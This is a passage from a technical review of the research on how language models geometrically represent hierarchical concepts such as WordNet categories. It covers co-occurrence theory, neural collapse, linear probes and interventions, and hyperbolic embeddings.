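Nonsense categories and untrained vectors produce the same two- and three-dimensional pictures, so the pictures are not evidence of how language models represent concepts. The simplex can't be counted as a discovery about language models either, although the controls don't affect the proof of Proposition 9. The right angles measured on complete lists are also not evidence, because nested lists of unrelated words have them too.

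The projections of held-out words are much stronger evidence. The ratio should be 1 for a held-out word that belongs to the category. If the vectors were unrelated, it would average 0, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N/d}$, which is 0.13 for the smallest lists, which had 35 words for estimation. Shuffling gave ratios of about 0, while the real ratios were close to 1 for most concepts. Repeated word forms probably raise the real ratios, but no one has shown that they explain them fully.

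The strongest finding is the similarity between sibling categories, which disappeared when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors. Neither high dimension nor set inclusion can explain it, because sibling categories mostly contain different words. Inflected forms can't explain it either, since "dog" and "dogs" are both on the mammal list and neither is on the bird list.

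## What word statistics alone would produce

In Gemma-2B, sibling categories have similar vectors even though they contain mostly different words. This similarity might come from a special way that language models store hierarchies. It might instead come from the text, because related words occur in similar contexts and any model that learns these regularities would arrange its vectors accordingly. Nava and Wyart argue for the second explanation. Two older lines of theory provide the background, one about what networks learn first and one about where they end up after long training.

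### Broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as "can fly". The network multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, with no non-linear steps. Using two matrices doesn't let the network compute anything that one couldn't, because their product is a single matrix, but it changes the order in which the network learns.

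The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$ called its singular value. If the weights start small, the two-layer network learns a pattern of strength $s$ to within a small error $\epsilon$ in a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of training. Strong patterns therefore come first.

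Suppose there are four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. All four grow, only the animals move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The SVD of this table has one pattern common to all items (strength 2.65), one that separates animals from plants (1.73), and two of strength 1 that separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. The pattern that separates animals from plants is stronger than the last two because more properties and more items contribute to it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the network learns the four patterns after about 2.1, 3.0, 4.6 and 4.6 units of $\tau$. In a network with a single weight matrix, a pattern of strength $s$ takes time $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, which gives 5.6, 5.2, 4.6 and 4.6 units, so the broader patterns are not learned first.

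Saxe and colleagues proved that this order holds for data from a simple model of evolution, in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally change. The theory also predicts temporary mistakes. Before the network learns to separate birds from fish, it treats all animals alike, so its prediction that a salmon can fly rises at first and then falls.

The proof assumes a linear network, slow training, small initial weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. It also assumes that the properties are given, whereas a language model is trained only on text. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) replaces the table of properties with one recording which words follow which contexts in the training text. For sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the SVD of the centred table separates animals from plants first and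 mammals from other animals second. A two-layer transformer (the standard architecture of language models) trained on such sentences distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20, and finer classes such as "lives in water" emerged between epochs 40 and 200.

The theory behind this result assumes that training can place each context embedding anywhere and that the model has at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words. The derivation of the learning order also replaces the usual loss with squared error. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so it does not meet these conditions. On small samples of real text, the individual SVD patterns had no clear meaning. Combinations of five to seven patterns were interpretable, but they mostly picked out grammatical classes such as past-tense verbs.

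Evidence from larger models is more about when categories emerge than the order in which they emerge. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the unembedding vectors of Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from these vectors. The categories became recognisable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. This early timing fits a theory in which simple statistics shape the vectors, but because all the categories were broad, the test doesn't show whether animals separated from plants before birds separated from fish.

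### Where long training leads

A different body of theory predicts that prolonged training erases hierarchies. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers that no longer made errors on the training data. Across three kinds of network and seven datasets, the final-layer activations of each class shrank towards a single point. The class means moved to the corners of a regular simplex, and the classifier's weights lined up with them. Classification then amounted to choosing the nearest class mean. This pattern is called neural collapse.

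In a regular simplex, all corners are equally far apart. With $K$ classes and the overall mean at the origin, any two class means have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$. A collapsed network that sorts pictures into dogs, cats, cars and trucks would therefore give every pair of class means a cosine of −1/3, and dogs would be no closer to cats than to trucks.

A network with neural collapse would still pass the child-minus-parent test. Suppose each class mean has length 1 and a dot product of −1/3 with every other class mean, and let the vector for animal be the average of dog and cat. Its dot product with dog is (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3, and its squared length is also 1/3, so dog minus animal is orthogonal to animal. The same holds for an invented category that contains dog and truck. Neural collapse preserves the right angles and the simplex but removes the similarity between siblings, which encodes the hierarchy.

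Next-token prediction violates the assumptions of the original work on neural collapse. Language models never reach zero training error, and their classes are tokens, which are numerous and differ enormously in frequency. A regular simplex with $K$ corners also needs $K-1$ dimensions, so Gemma's vocabulary can't form one because it has far more tokens than the model has dimensions. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured several indicators of neural collapse in hundreds of language models and found that they strengthen with model size and training, even though full collapse is not possible.

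*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) combines the two theories. Most long contexts occur only once in a training corpus, each with a single next word, so they share no next words that could make their vectors similar. Neural collapse theory then predicts that the vectors should not reflect meaning. The researchers tested this by training small transformers on artificial languages. In one language, each example had a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations had its own label, so the labels did not indicate that a red circle and a red square share a colour.

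At around epoch 30, the context embeddings were similar in proportion to the attributes they shared. By epoch 10,000 this structure had weakened and the embeddings had moved towards the regular simplex. Larger models showed the early structure more strongly and later moved closer to the simplex. Models trained on a language with nested grammatical structure went through the same two stages, although the narrowest models retained more of the early structure.

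Real language models usually train on most of their data only once, so they may never leave the early phase. Zhao and colleagues did not resolve this, because all their models trained on the same examples many times.

### From co-occurrence to word vectors

Nava and Wyart set aside the course of training and ask what geometry follows from the statistics themselves. They use word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words found near it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ the overall probabilities of the two words. The theory uses the matrix

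$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)}$$

An entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as they would by chance, 0.67 if they occur together twice that often, and never more than 2.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on the same earlier result, that word2vec approximately learns the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. An eigenvector $\phi_\mu$ here assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_\mu$ measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. The vector of word $i$ has the coordinates

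$$w_{i\mu} = \phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}$$

If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues and the word vectors keep all of its eigenvalues, the dot product of two word vectors equals the matrix entry for those two words. The actual matrix has some negative eigenvalues, which ordinary vectors cannot reproduce, so Nava and Wyart drop them.

Their main assumption is that the average entry depends only on the number of WordNet links between two words and falls as that number grows. They checked it on the English Wikipedia of November 2023, counting pairs of words up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The averages fell roughly exponentially with the number of links $d$, and the fitted curve is

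$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\,d}$$

The table converts the curve into frequencies. The last column gives the cosine between the two word vectors that the theory predicts.

| Links | Example | $f(d)$ | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times | 0.29 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times | 0.08 |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times | 0.02 |
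| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times | 0.01 |

The effect is already weak for siblings and almost vanishes for words in different branches. Individual pairs also vary around these averages, which the theory does not model. Co-occurrence fell with distance even among pairs whose nearest shared ancestor was at the same depth, which suggests that distance is not just a stand-in for how specific that ancestor is.

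### Scaling modes and wavelet modes

The theorems apply to perfect binary trees, in which every word above the lowest level has exactly two children and all branches have the same depth. An appendix extends them to trees with more children per word. For example, a perfect binary tree of seven words could have organism at the top, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal.

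Exchanging bird and fish changes no distance in this tree, and neither does exchanging the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch. Because the matrix depends only on distances, its eigenvectors can respect these symmetries. Nava and Wyart show that they come in two kinds:

- A scaling mode gives the same value to all words at the same depth. It can distinguish general words from specific ones, but not plants from animals.
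- A wavelet mode belongs to one branching point. Words at the same depth on one side of the branching share a value, words at that depth on the other side have the opposite value, and all words outside the two sides have the value 0. Within one side, the sign can change from one depth to the next.

The two kinds don't mix because a word outside a branching is equally far from its two sides, so the contributions from those sides cancel.

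A second theorem describes how the modes are ordered by eigenvalue. If $f$ is positive, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a scaling mode in which all words have the same sign. If $f$ also decreases with distance, the strongest wavelet mode at each branching is positive throughout one branch and negative throughout the other. The strongest mode at a higher branching then has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the strongest mode at a lower one. The leading wavelet modes therefore divide the tree from coarse to fine, the same order in which the network of Saxe and colleagues learns.

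### The seven-word tree

With the fitted curve, the 7 × 7 matrix has 1.967 on the diagonal and the values from the table elsewhere. Its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | Kind | Values given to the words |
|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | scaling | organism 0.48; plant, animal 0.47; the four lowest words 0.28 |
| 2.71 | wavelet | plant 0.45; flower, tree 0.39; organism 0; animal −0.45; bird, fish −0.39 |
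| 1.80 | wavelet | flower 0.71; tree −0.71; the rest 0 |
| 1.80 | wavelet | bird 0.71; fish −0.71; the rest 0 |
| 1.73 | scaling | organism −0.72; plant, animal −0.05; the four lowest words 0.35 |
| 1.20 | wavelet | plant 0.55; flower, tree −0.32; organism 0; animal −0.55; bird, fish 0.32 |
| 1.06 | scaling | organism 0.50; plant, animal −0.53; the four lowest words 0.22 |

The first mode is common to all the words. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two make the finer splits.

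The broad split is stronger because words lower in the hierarchy add to it. The words "plant" and "animal" alone would give a contrast with an eigenvalue of $f(0) - f(2) = 1.80$, the same as for "bird" and "fish". Including their descendants raises it to 2.71, because "flower" and "tree" occur more often with "plant" than with "animal".

The gaps between eigenvalues also indicate which splits are likely to survive noise. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, noise can rotate an eigenvector substantially only if it is comparable in size to the gap between that eigenvector's eigenvalue and the others. The gap below the plant–animal split is 0.91. The two finer splits have the same eigenvalue, and the next mode is only 0.07 lower, so even slight irregularities in real text can blend them.

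### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart needed words that had a single clear position in WordNet. They began with 17,566 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma, then assigned one word to each synset and avoided ambiguous words, which left 11,735. Where a synset had several parents, they kept the one that put it deepest in the hierarchy. For each possible top word, they then sampled up to 5,000 perfect binary trees of 15 words, with three levels below the top word.

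They computed the vectors that word2vec training should approximately produce, without running the training itself. They used 2,048 eigenvectors of the Wikipedia matrix to match Gemma's dimension. They then compared these vectors, and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors for the same words, with the theoretical matrix $f(d)$ for each tree.

Comparing single eigenvectors would be misleading, because modes with equal eigenvalues can mix freely. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the whole space spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors:

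$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors of the measured and theoretical matrices, respectively, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two spaces are identical and averages $k/15$ for a random space.

Both sets of vectors scored well above a control that randomly reassigned vectors to words across the vocabulary. They also scored higher than a stricter control, which kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree to test whether the arrangement matters beyond the words being related. The results were similar for Gemma with and without whitening, and for a different decay curve. Changing the factor 1.967 rescales every eigenvalue equally and does not change the eigenvectors, so the comparison with Gemma depends on one fitted number, the decay rate,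 which comes from Wikipedia rather than from the model.

The sample is effectively small, because only 21 top words had enough descendants for a tree of this size, and the thousands of trees under each one reuse many of the same words. For trees of seven words, 144 top words had enough descendants, and most of these also scored above the stricter control. The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which were given each word without a surrounding sentence.

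### Right angles without a language model

Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without text or a neural network, and applied Park and colleagues' concept-vector estimator to them. These vectors approximately passed the child-minus-parent test with independent samples, and held-out words projected more strongly onto their own concept's vector than random words did. Both results had more scatter than in Gemma.

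The seven-word tree shows that the right angles come from averaging over words. The theory gives every word vector the same length, so the vector for "animal" minus the vector for "organism" can't be orthogonal to the vector for "organism", and their cosine is −0.60. A concept vector is an average over many words. If the animal concept is the mean of "animal", "bird" and "fish", and the organism concept is the mean of all seven words, their dot product is 0.469 and the squared length of the organism vector is 0.479. Because these values are close, the difference between the two concept vectors is nearly orthogonal to the organism vector, with a cosine of −0.02.

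If the lists contained only the four lowest words, the cosine would be exactly zero for any curve $f$, because each of these words has the same average similarity to the whole set. Nested lists are enough to explain this zero, but not the near-zero cosines with independent samples. Repeated forms such as "dog" and "dogs" complicated that test on Gemma, but they can't explain the near-zero cosines here, because the vocabulary for the artificial vectors has one word per synset.

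### Whether a special mechanism is needed

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry of hierarchies in language models doesn't require a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Vectors that contain only a decay with distance reproduce the right angles, and the same decay makes siblings similar. This is good evidence for the narrower claim that neither the right angles nor the similarity of siblings is enough by itself to show that language models treat hierarchies in a special way.

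The claim that co-occurrence causes the geometry in Gemma has less support. The theorems apply to any matrix of similarities that fall with distance in the tree, whatever produced it. A match with Gemma's eigenvectors shows that similarity in Gemma falls in roughly this way, but other regularities could also cause this, such as which words can fill the same gap in a sentence. The right angles that Shang and colleagues measured in vision models can't all come from text, since one model, MAE-Base, learned from images alone. That result suggests either that hierarchical data of any kind produces the geometry, as the theory of Saxe and colleagues would predict, or that right angles arise too easily to be good evidence of a hierarchy.

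Altering the statistics and retraining would test the cause more directly. Karkada and colleagues did something similar for calendar months, which form a circle in word vectors and in language models. When they removed every sentence in which two months appear together, the word vectors kept the circle. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency changes with the time of year, which still carry the seasonal information. If the same is true of taxonomies, the arrangement of "bird" and "fish" depends on the whole vocabulary, not just on how often those two words appear together. Nava and Wyart did not run a comparable experiment.

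Their theory also covers only words with one meaning and one fixed vector, and they name transformer training and ambiguous words as open problems. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that the arrangement of concepts shared by different language models cannot be reduced to co-occurrence, and that scrambling the surrounding text destroys the agreement between models. The paper measures words in context, so its results limit the theory's scope but don't contradict the theory's account of unembedding vectors.

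Nava and Wyart write that the organisation may be useful for a model's function "but is not driven by it". Whether a model uses a geometry is a separate question from where the geometry comes from. If a model had the seven theoretical word vectors as its unembedding vectors, adding a vector of length 1 along the second axis, towards the animals, would multiply the odds of "bird" against "flower" by about 3.6 and leave the odds of "bird" against "fish" unchanged. Word statistics alone would therefore produce nearly the behaviour that Park and colleagues require of an animal vector. The steering is not exact because the odds of "animal" against "bird" would also change, by a factor of 1.1.

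Unembedding vectors always affect the output, because the logits depend on them directly. For hidden layers, only interventions can show that the model uses the geometry. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests this by editing hidden states to change the parent category that a model predicts.

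## Probes of hidden layers

The softmax formula links vectors exactly to predictions only at the final layer. A word also has no single vector in hidden layers, because its activation depends on the sentence.

### Why whitening has no direct counterpart

Park and colleagues whiten a fixed list of unembedding vectors, but a middle layer has no such list. Researchers usually whiten with the covariance of a sample of activations instead, so the result depends on the texts in the sample. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are orthogonal after whitening if the variances along the two axes are 9 and 1. If another sample of texts gives variances of 4 and 1 in the same model, the whitened vectors are (1.5, 1) and (1.5, −1), which have a cosine of 0.38 and so are not orthogonal.

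Hu and colleagues respond to this problem by avoiding any claim that depends on the softmax and comparing only the similarities among words. Shang and colleagues instead whiten each model's activations with their own covariance to approximate the causal inner product. They show why with an invented representation that contains no information about one of two concepts. A formula that adds up the effects of the two concepts still explains 99% of the variance, because the other concept dominates. After whitening, it explains 56%. This is a good reason not to let one axis dominate, but it doesn't show that the whitened angles follow from the model's predictions, as the final-layer argument is meant to.

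### Context moves each word differently

Hu and colleagues measured how much context matters in 23 base models (models without instruction training) from six families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five prompts that asked about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situation, emotional associations or general knowledge. They then subtracted each word's activation in the neutral prompt from its activation in each of the other five.

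In the four models examined in most detail, the leading direction explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in these displacements. If context added the same vector to every word, the displacements would all point the same way. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract words did (concreteness and deviation correlated at −0.21 to −0.41).

The relations among words were more stable across models. For most pairs of models, a score for how similarly they arranged the words stayed above 0.7 at matching depths, where 1 means the same arrangement up to rotation and scale. A weighted average of other words' displacements in one model also predicted the displacements of held-out words better when the weights came from another model than when they were random.

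Hu and colleagues' result means that a right angle found in one context may not hold in another. Suppose animal is at (2, 0) and mammal is at (2, 1), so the difference between them, (0, 1), is orthogonal to animal. If a new context moves mammal to (2.5, 1) and leaves animal in place, the difference becomes (0.5, 1), and its cosine with animal is 0.45 instead of 0. Averaging over many contexts gives each concept a single vector, but the angle then describes the averages and not any particular sentence. Hu and colleagues don't test hierarchical orthogonality, because they don't compare parent categories with their children, and only one of their contexts is a prompt about categories.

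### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a function, usually a weighted sum of an activation's entries, that researchers fit to predict a property such as "is a mammal". If the probe succeeds on words it wasn't fitted to, the property can be read linearly from the layer. Later parts of the network could then extract it in the same way.

A linear probe can succeed even when the concepts it detects aren't orthogonal. An invertible change of coordinates alters the angles but, once the probe is adjusted to match, not the probe's accuracy, just as it leaves the softmax probabilities the same. In an earlier example, the cosine between animal and mammal minus animal was −0.58, yet a linear probe could identify every animal word and every mammal word without error.

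A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Testing this requires changing the activations. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to read depth and pairwise distance while language models worked through artificial trees. Performance fell when they removed the subspaces the probes had found, so the models depended on those subspaces. They also found similar but weaker structure in mathematical reasoning. The trees were part of the task, not the meanings of words, so the result isn't evidence about the angle between the representations of "animal" and "mammal".

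### A separate map for each level

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues went further with word meanings in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They write each link in a hierarchy as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Japan, "part of", Eastern Asia. The relation carries a label for its depth, so the link from Japan to Eastern Asia and the link from Eastern Asia to Asia count as different relations. Each relation has its own linear map from the child's activation $s$ to the parent's activation $o$ in a later layer:

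$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ is the average Jacobian of the model's computation. A Jacobian measures how much each output entry changes when one input entry changes slightly. Sakata and colleagues estimated each map from eight examples and averaged the results over five random selections.

They then approximately inverted the map to find a direction for each parent concept. They applied a low-rank pseudo-inverse of $W_r$ to $o - b_r$, averaged the results over all examples with the same parent, and scaled the average to length one. The vector for "part of Japan" is thus a typical direction for the activations of places in Japan.

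The data covered five domains, and every item had exactly one parent. The lowest level had 27,971 locations, 4,464 research topics, 461 organisms, 235 organisations and 224 people. Names could be several tokens long, which the final-layer method doesn't allow. The researchers kept only the links that a model could already identify in a multiple-choice test, which left 25,037 locations and 1,959 research topics for Llama 3.1 8B. They split the data by branch, for example estimating the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing them on Asia and Africa.

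The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy. Accuracy is the share of children whose activation has a larger dot product with the correct parent's vector than with any other parent's. The intervention test edits the activation of a word such as "Paris" in "Paris is part of" at every layer, subtracting the vector for France and adding the one for Germany. It succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". The averaging baseline uses the mean activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector. The other is a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier.

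| Domain | Accuracy: averaging | Accuracy: SVM | Accuracy: maps | Intervention: averaging | Intervention: SVM | Intervention: maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41 | 55 | 68 | 42 | 58 | 67 |
| Research topics | 29 | 36 | 52 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| People | 47 | 63 | 89 | 10 | 32 | 65 |
| Organisations | 35 | 72 | 93 | 7 | 35 | 57 |
| Organisms | 44 | 55 | 72 | 18 | 28 | 57 |

The maps did better throughout, even though the SVM had seen some of the test data. The best layers were in the middle of the network. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the child's activation came from layer 12 and the parent's from layer 21. For Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers, they came from layers 25 and 28. The researchers chose the layers and the rank of the pseudo-inverse by searching for the best scores, so the reported results may be slightly too high.

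The intervention results depend on the prompt. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice format with plain sentences such as "Toyota is a", the success rate in Llama 3.1 8B rose to between 57% and 92%, depending on the domain. In Qwen3 14B, the rate for organisms rose from 12% to 47%. They suggest that Qwen3 14B's low scores may mean that the representations behind its predictions aren't linear, but at least part of the weakness comes from how the maps find directions. With the plain sentences, the averaging baseline, which makes the same kind of linear edit, succeeded more often than the maps on organisms (54% against 47%) and locations (79% against 71%).

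The transfer test applied one domain's map to another domain. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but the interventions worked much less well and almost never succeeded for some pairs. The directions that change predictions therefore seem to be specific to a domain, although information about hierarchy can still be read with another domain's map. The experiment doesn't show whether a map from countries to regions would also work from regions to continents.

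Sakata and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. They compared the shapes using persistent homology, which records how clusters merge and loops form as points are joined over growing distances. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. Some of this gap may come from processing, because the hierarchical points were averages that had been passed through the inverse map and scaled to length one, while the nouns' activations came directly from the model. Applying the inverse maps to the ordinary nouns as well would be a fairer control.

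None of this measures hierarchical orthogonality, because the scaling removes the lengths on which it depends.

The errors also show that separate maps don't guarantee a consistent hierarchy. The maps for Llama 3.1 8B placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia, and classed the dolphin correctly as a cetacean but also as a fish. An intervention only has to make one parent overtake another to succeed, so the interventions don't test consistency. If adding "soccer player" and subtracting "baseball player" left the probability of "athlete" unchanged, that would be evidence that the model keeps the levels separate.

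### Recovering distances in WordNet

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to recover the whole noun hierarchy with a single probe. They adapted a method from research on grammar, which looks for a linear transformation $B$ that makes squared distances between activations match distances in a tree:

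$$\lVert B^\top(h_i - h_j)\rVert_2^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the number of WordNet links between synsets $i$ and $j$, and the transformed vectors have 200 dimensions. The data consisted of 35,352 synsets, each paired with one word or phrase. To limit ambiguity, the researchers preferred words that belonged to few synsets and removed 9,593 very specific senses. They held out about 20% of each category for testing.

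The score is the correlation between the true distances and the probe's distances. It rose with model size, from 0.12 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.29 for the one with 1.4 billion. Llama 2 reached 0.42 with 7 billion parameters and 0.41 with 13 billion. Within a model, the score was highest in the middle layers. These layers therefore make the hierarchy easier for a linear probe to read than it is in the token embeddings.

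Some of the score may come from overlapping words, since "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and share a word. The researchers tested this by comparing English speech models with models of the same sizes trained only on music. The music models scored 0.07 to 0.08 and the speech models scored 0.08 to 0.10, so most of the speech models' score probably came from sound. The larger text models scored much higher, but their inputs contain the same overlaps.

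Squared distances are directly related to right angles, unlike classification accuracy. Suppose organism, animal and mammal are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared distance is 1 from organism to animal, 1 from animal to mammal and 2 from organism to mammal, the same as the numbers of links between them in the tree. If mammal were at (2, 0), in line with the other two, its squared distance from organism would be 4. A perfect fit therefore requires every step down the tree to be orthogonal to the next, as in part (d) of Theorem 8. It also requires the steps from a parent to two of its children to be orthogonal to each other, which is not part of the theorem.

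The measured correlations are too low to establish either pattern. Even a perfect fit would be ambiguous, because fitting $B$ means choosing the inner product $BB^\top$ that makes the distances match, so the right angles would result partly from the fit. Whether the distances look like those of a tree before any fitting is a separate question. Distances also don't depend on the origin, so they can't test part (a), which involves the parent's own vector.

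Orhan and colleagues also tested Saxe and colleagues' prediction that networks learn broad categories before narrow ones, and found no such order. For example, primates, rodents and carnivores did not separate from one another before dogs separated from cats. This is limited evidence against the theory, because the category scores they plot over training appear to come from a speech model, in which semantic structure was weak.

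### Angles at every layer

Shang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on hierarchical orthogonality in hidden layers. They found that the average cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference was near zero throughout the network, although WordNet distances were easiest to read from the middle layers. Both results can hold because the average angle can stay the same while the amount of readable detail changes.

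The random-parent control gave an average cosine of −0.71, as expected for unrelated vectors, so it is more useful for checking how similar siblings are. Subtracting the random concept, instead of the parent, from two siblings gave vectors with a cosine of 0.73. If all the original vectors have equal length and the random concept is unrelated to both siblings, the cosine between the siblings is about 0.46. The estimate from the true parents was about 0.37, so both calculations suggest that siblings have similar vectors.

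Shang and colleagues also found that differences between concepts, such as dog minus cat, are similar across models. They reduced the activations to 500 dimensions, whitened them and aligned each pair of models with a single rotation or reflection. The average cosine between the same difference in two models was then 0.91 for two language models, 0.73 for two vision models, and 0.49 for a language model and a vision model. It was near zero for untrained networks. The positions of the concepts agreed much less, with a cosine of 0.36 between language models, partly because this comparison includes each model's mean activation.

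This agreement only partly supports hierarchical orthogonality, which also depends on the parent's own vector, and that vector changes with the origin. Two models could have the same direction from animal to mammal but differ in whether it is orthogonal to the vector for animal. The near-zero averages are therefore consistent with the final-layer pattern but don't establish it for individual concepts. They also wouldn't identify a mechanism for hierarchy, since Nava and Wyart obtained similar angles from word co-occurrence alone.

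## Embeddings trained in hyperbolic space

Some researchers use probes and angle measurements to look for hierarchies in models that learned to predict text. Others start with a hierarchy and train vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits trees, until the distances between the vectors match the links in the hierarchy. Their results show what this training objective can produce, but they aren't evidence that ordinary language models, which are trained without it, arrange concepts the same way.

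### Why trees suit negative curvature

Suppose every node of a tree has three neighbours. Three nodes are then one step from the root, and 1,536 are ten steps from it. To draw the tree on a flat plane, one could put the nodes $\ell$ steps from the root on a circle of radius $\ell$. The circle of radius 10 has a circumference of $2\pi \times 10$, or about 63, which leaves about 0.04 units for each node.

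Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, and its circles grow much faster than those in flat space. In a hyperbolic plane of curvature −1, the circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$, which is about 69,000 at radius 10 and leaves 45 units for each node. The volume of a hyperbolic ball also grows exponentially with its radius, while a ball in $n$ flat dimensions grows only as $r^n$. Hyperbolic space has the greatest advantage when there are few dimensions, because $r^n$ grows quickly when $n$ is large. Doubling the radius of a ball in 50 flat dimensions multiplies its volume by about $10^{15}$.

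The Poincaré ball is a map of the whole of hyperbolic space inside a ball of radius 1. The distance between two points $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Both factors in the denominator approach zero near the edge of the ball, so small gaps there represent large distances, and the edge itself is infinitely far from any point inside.

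The table compares two routes between points at the same radius whose directions from the centre are at right angles.

| Radius of both points | Shortest distance | Distance by way of the centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.68 | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 5.20 | 5.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 9.89 | 10.59 | 0.93 |

For two points at the same radius and 90 degrees apart, the shortest path in flat space is 0.71 times as long as the path through the centre, whatever the radius. In the Poincaré ball, the shortest path saves at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so for points far from the centre the two paths are almost equally long. A tree has a similar property, because the only path between two branches runs through their shared ancestor. If two points at radius 0.99 are only 10 degrees apart, the distance between them falls to 5.71. The shortest path then turns back well before the centre, much as the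 path between two breeds of dog goes up only to "dog" and not to "animal".

*Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) cites a theorem that any tree can be embedded in the two-dimensional Poincaré disc with arbitrarily little distortion of its distances. Ordinary distances in flat space can't do this with any number of dimensions. Squared flat distances, which Orhan and colleagues fitted with their probe, can match any tree exactly, using one dimension per link.

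### Poincaré embeddings of WordNet

Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, trained a vector for each of WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets. Their data was a list of 743,241 pairs that contained every indirect link as well as the direct ones, so "dog" was paired with "animal" as well as with "canine". They minimised the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(u,v)} \left( d(u,v) + \log \sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(u)} e^{-d(u,w)} \right)$$

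The published formula has the opposite sign, which is evidently a misprint, because minimising it would push linked nouns apart. The outer sum runs over the linked pairs. The set $\mathcal{N}(u)$ contains $u$ and the nouns not linked to it, and training used ten of these, chosen at random, for each pair. The loss is low when linked nouns are closer together than unlinked ones.

The distance is the same in both directions, so the loss doesn't indicate which noun of a pair is more general. The vectors' positions do, because a general noun has to be close to many others and so ends up near the centre of the ball, where distances to all other points are relatively small.

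For each pair of linked nouns, the researchers took one noun and ranked the other by its distance from the first, among all the nouns not linked to the first. They summarised the rankings by mean average precision (MAP), which is 100% if linked nouns always rank ahead of unlinked ones. The reconstruction test used all the links in training, so it measured how much the space could hold. The link prediction test left some links out of training. The flat baseline used squared distance with the same loss.

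| MAP (%) by number of dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, flat | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Reconstruction, Poincaré | 82.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Link prediction, flat | 2.4 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 28.6 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Link prediction, Poincaré | 82.5 | 85.2 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 85.6 | 85.5 |

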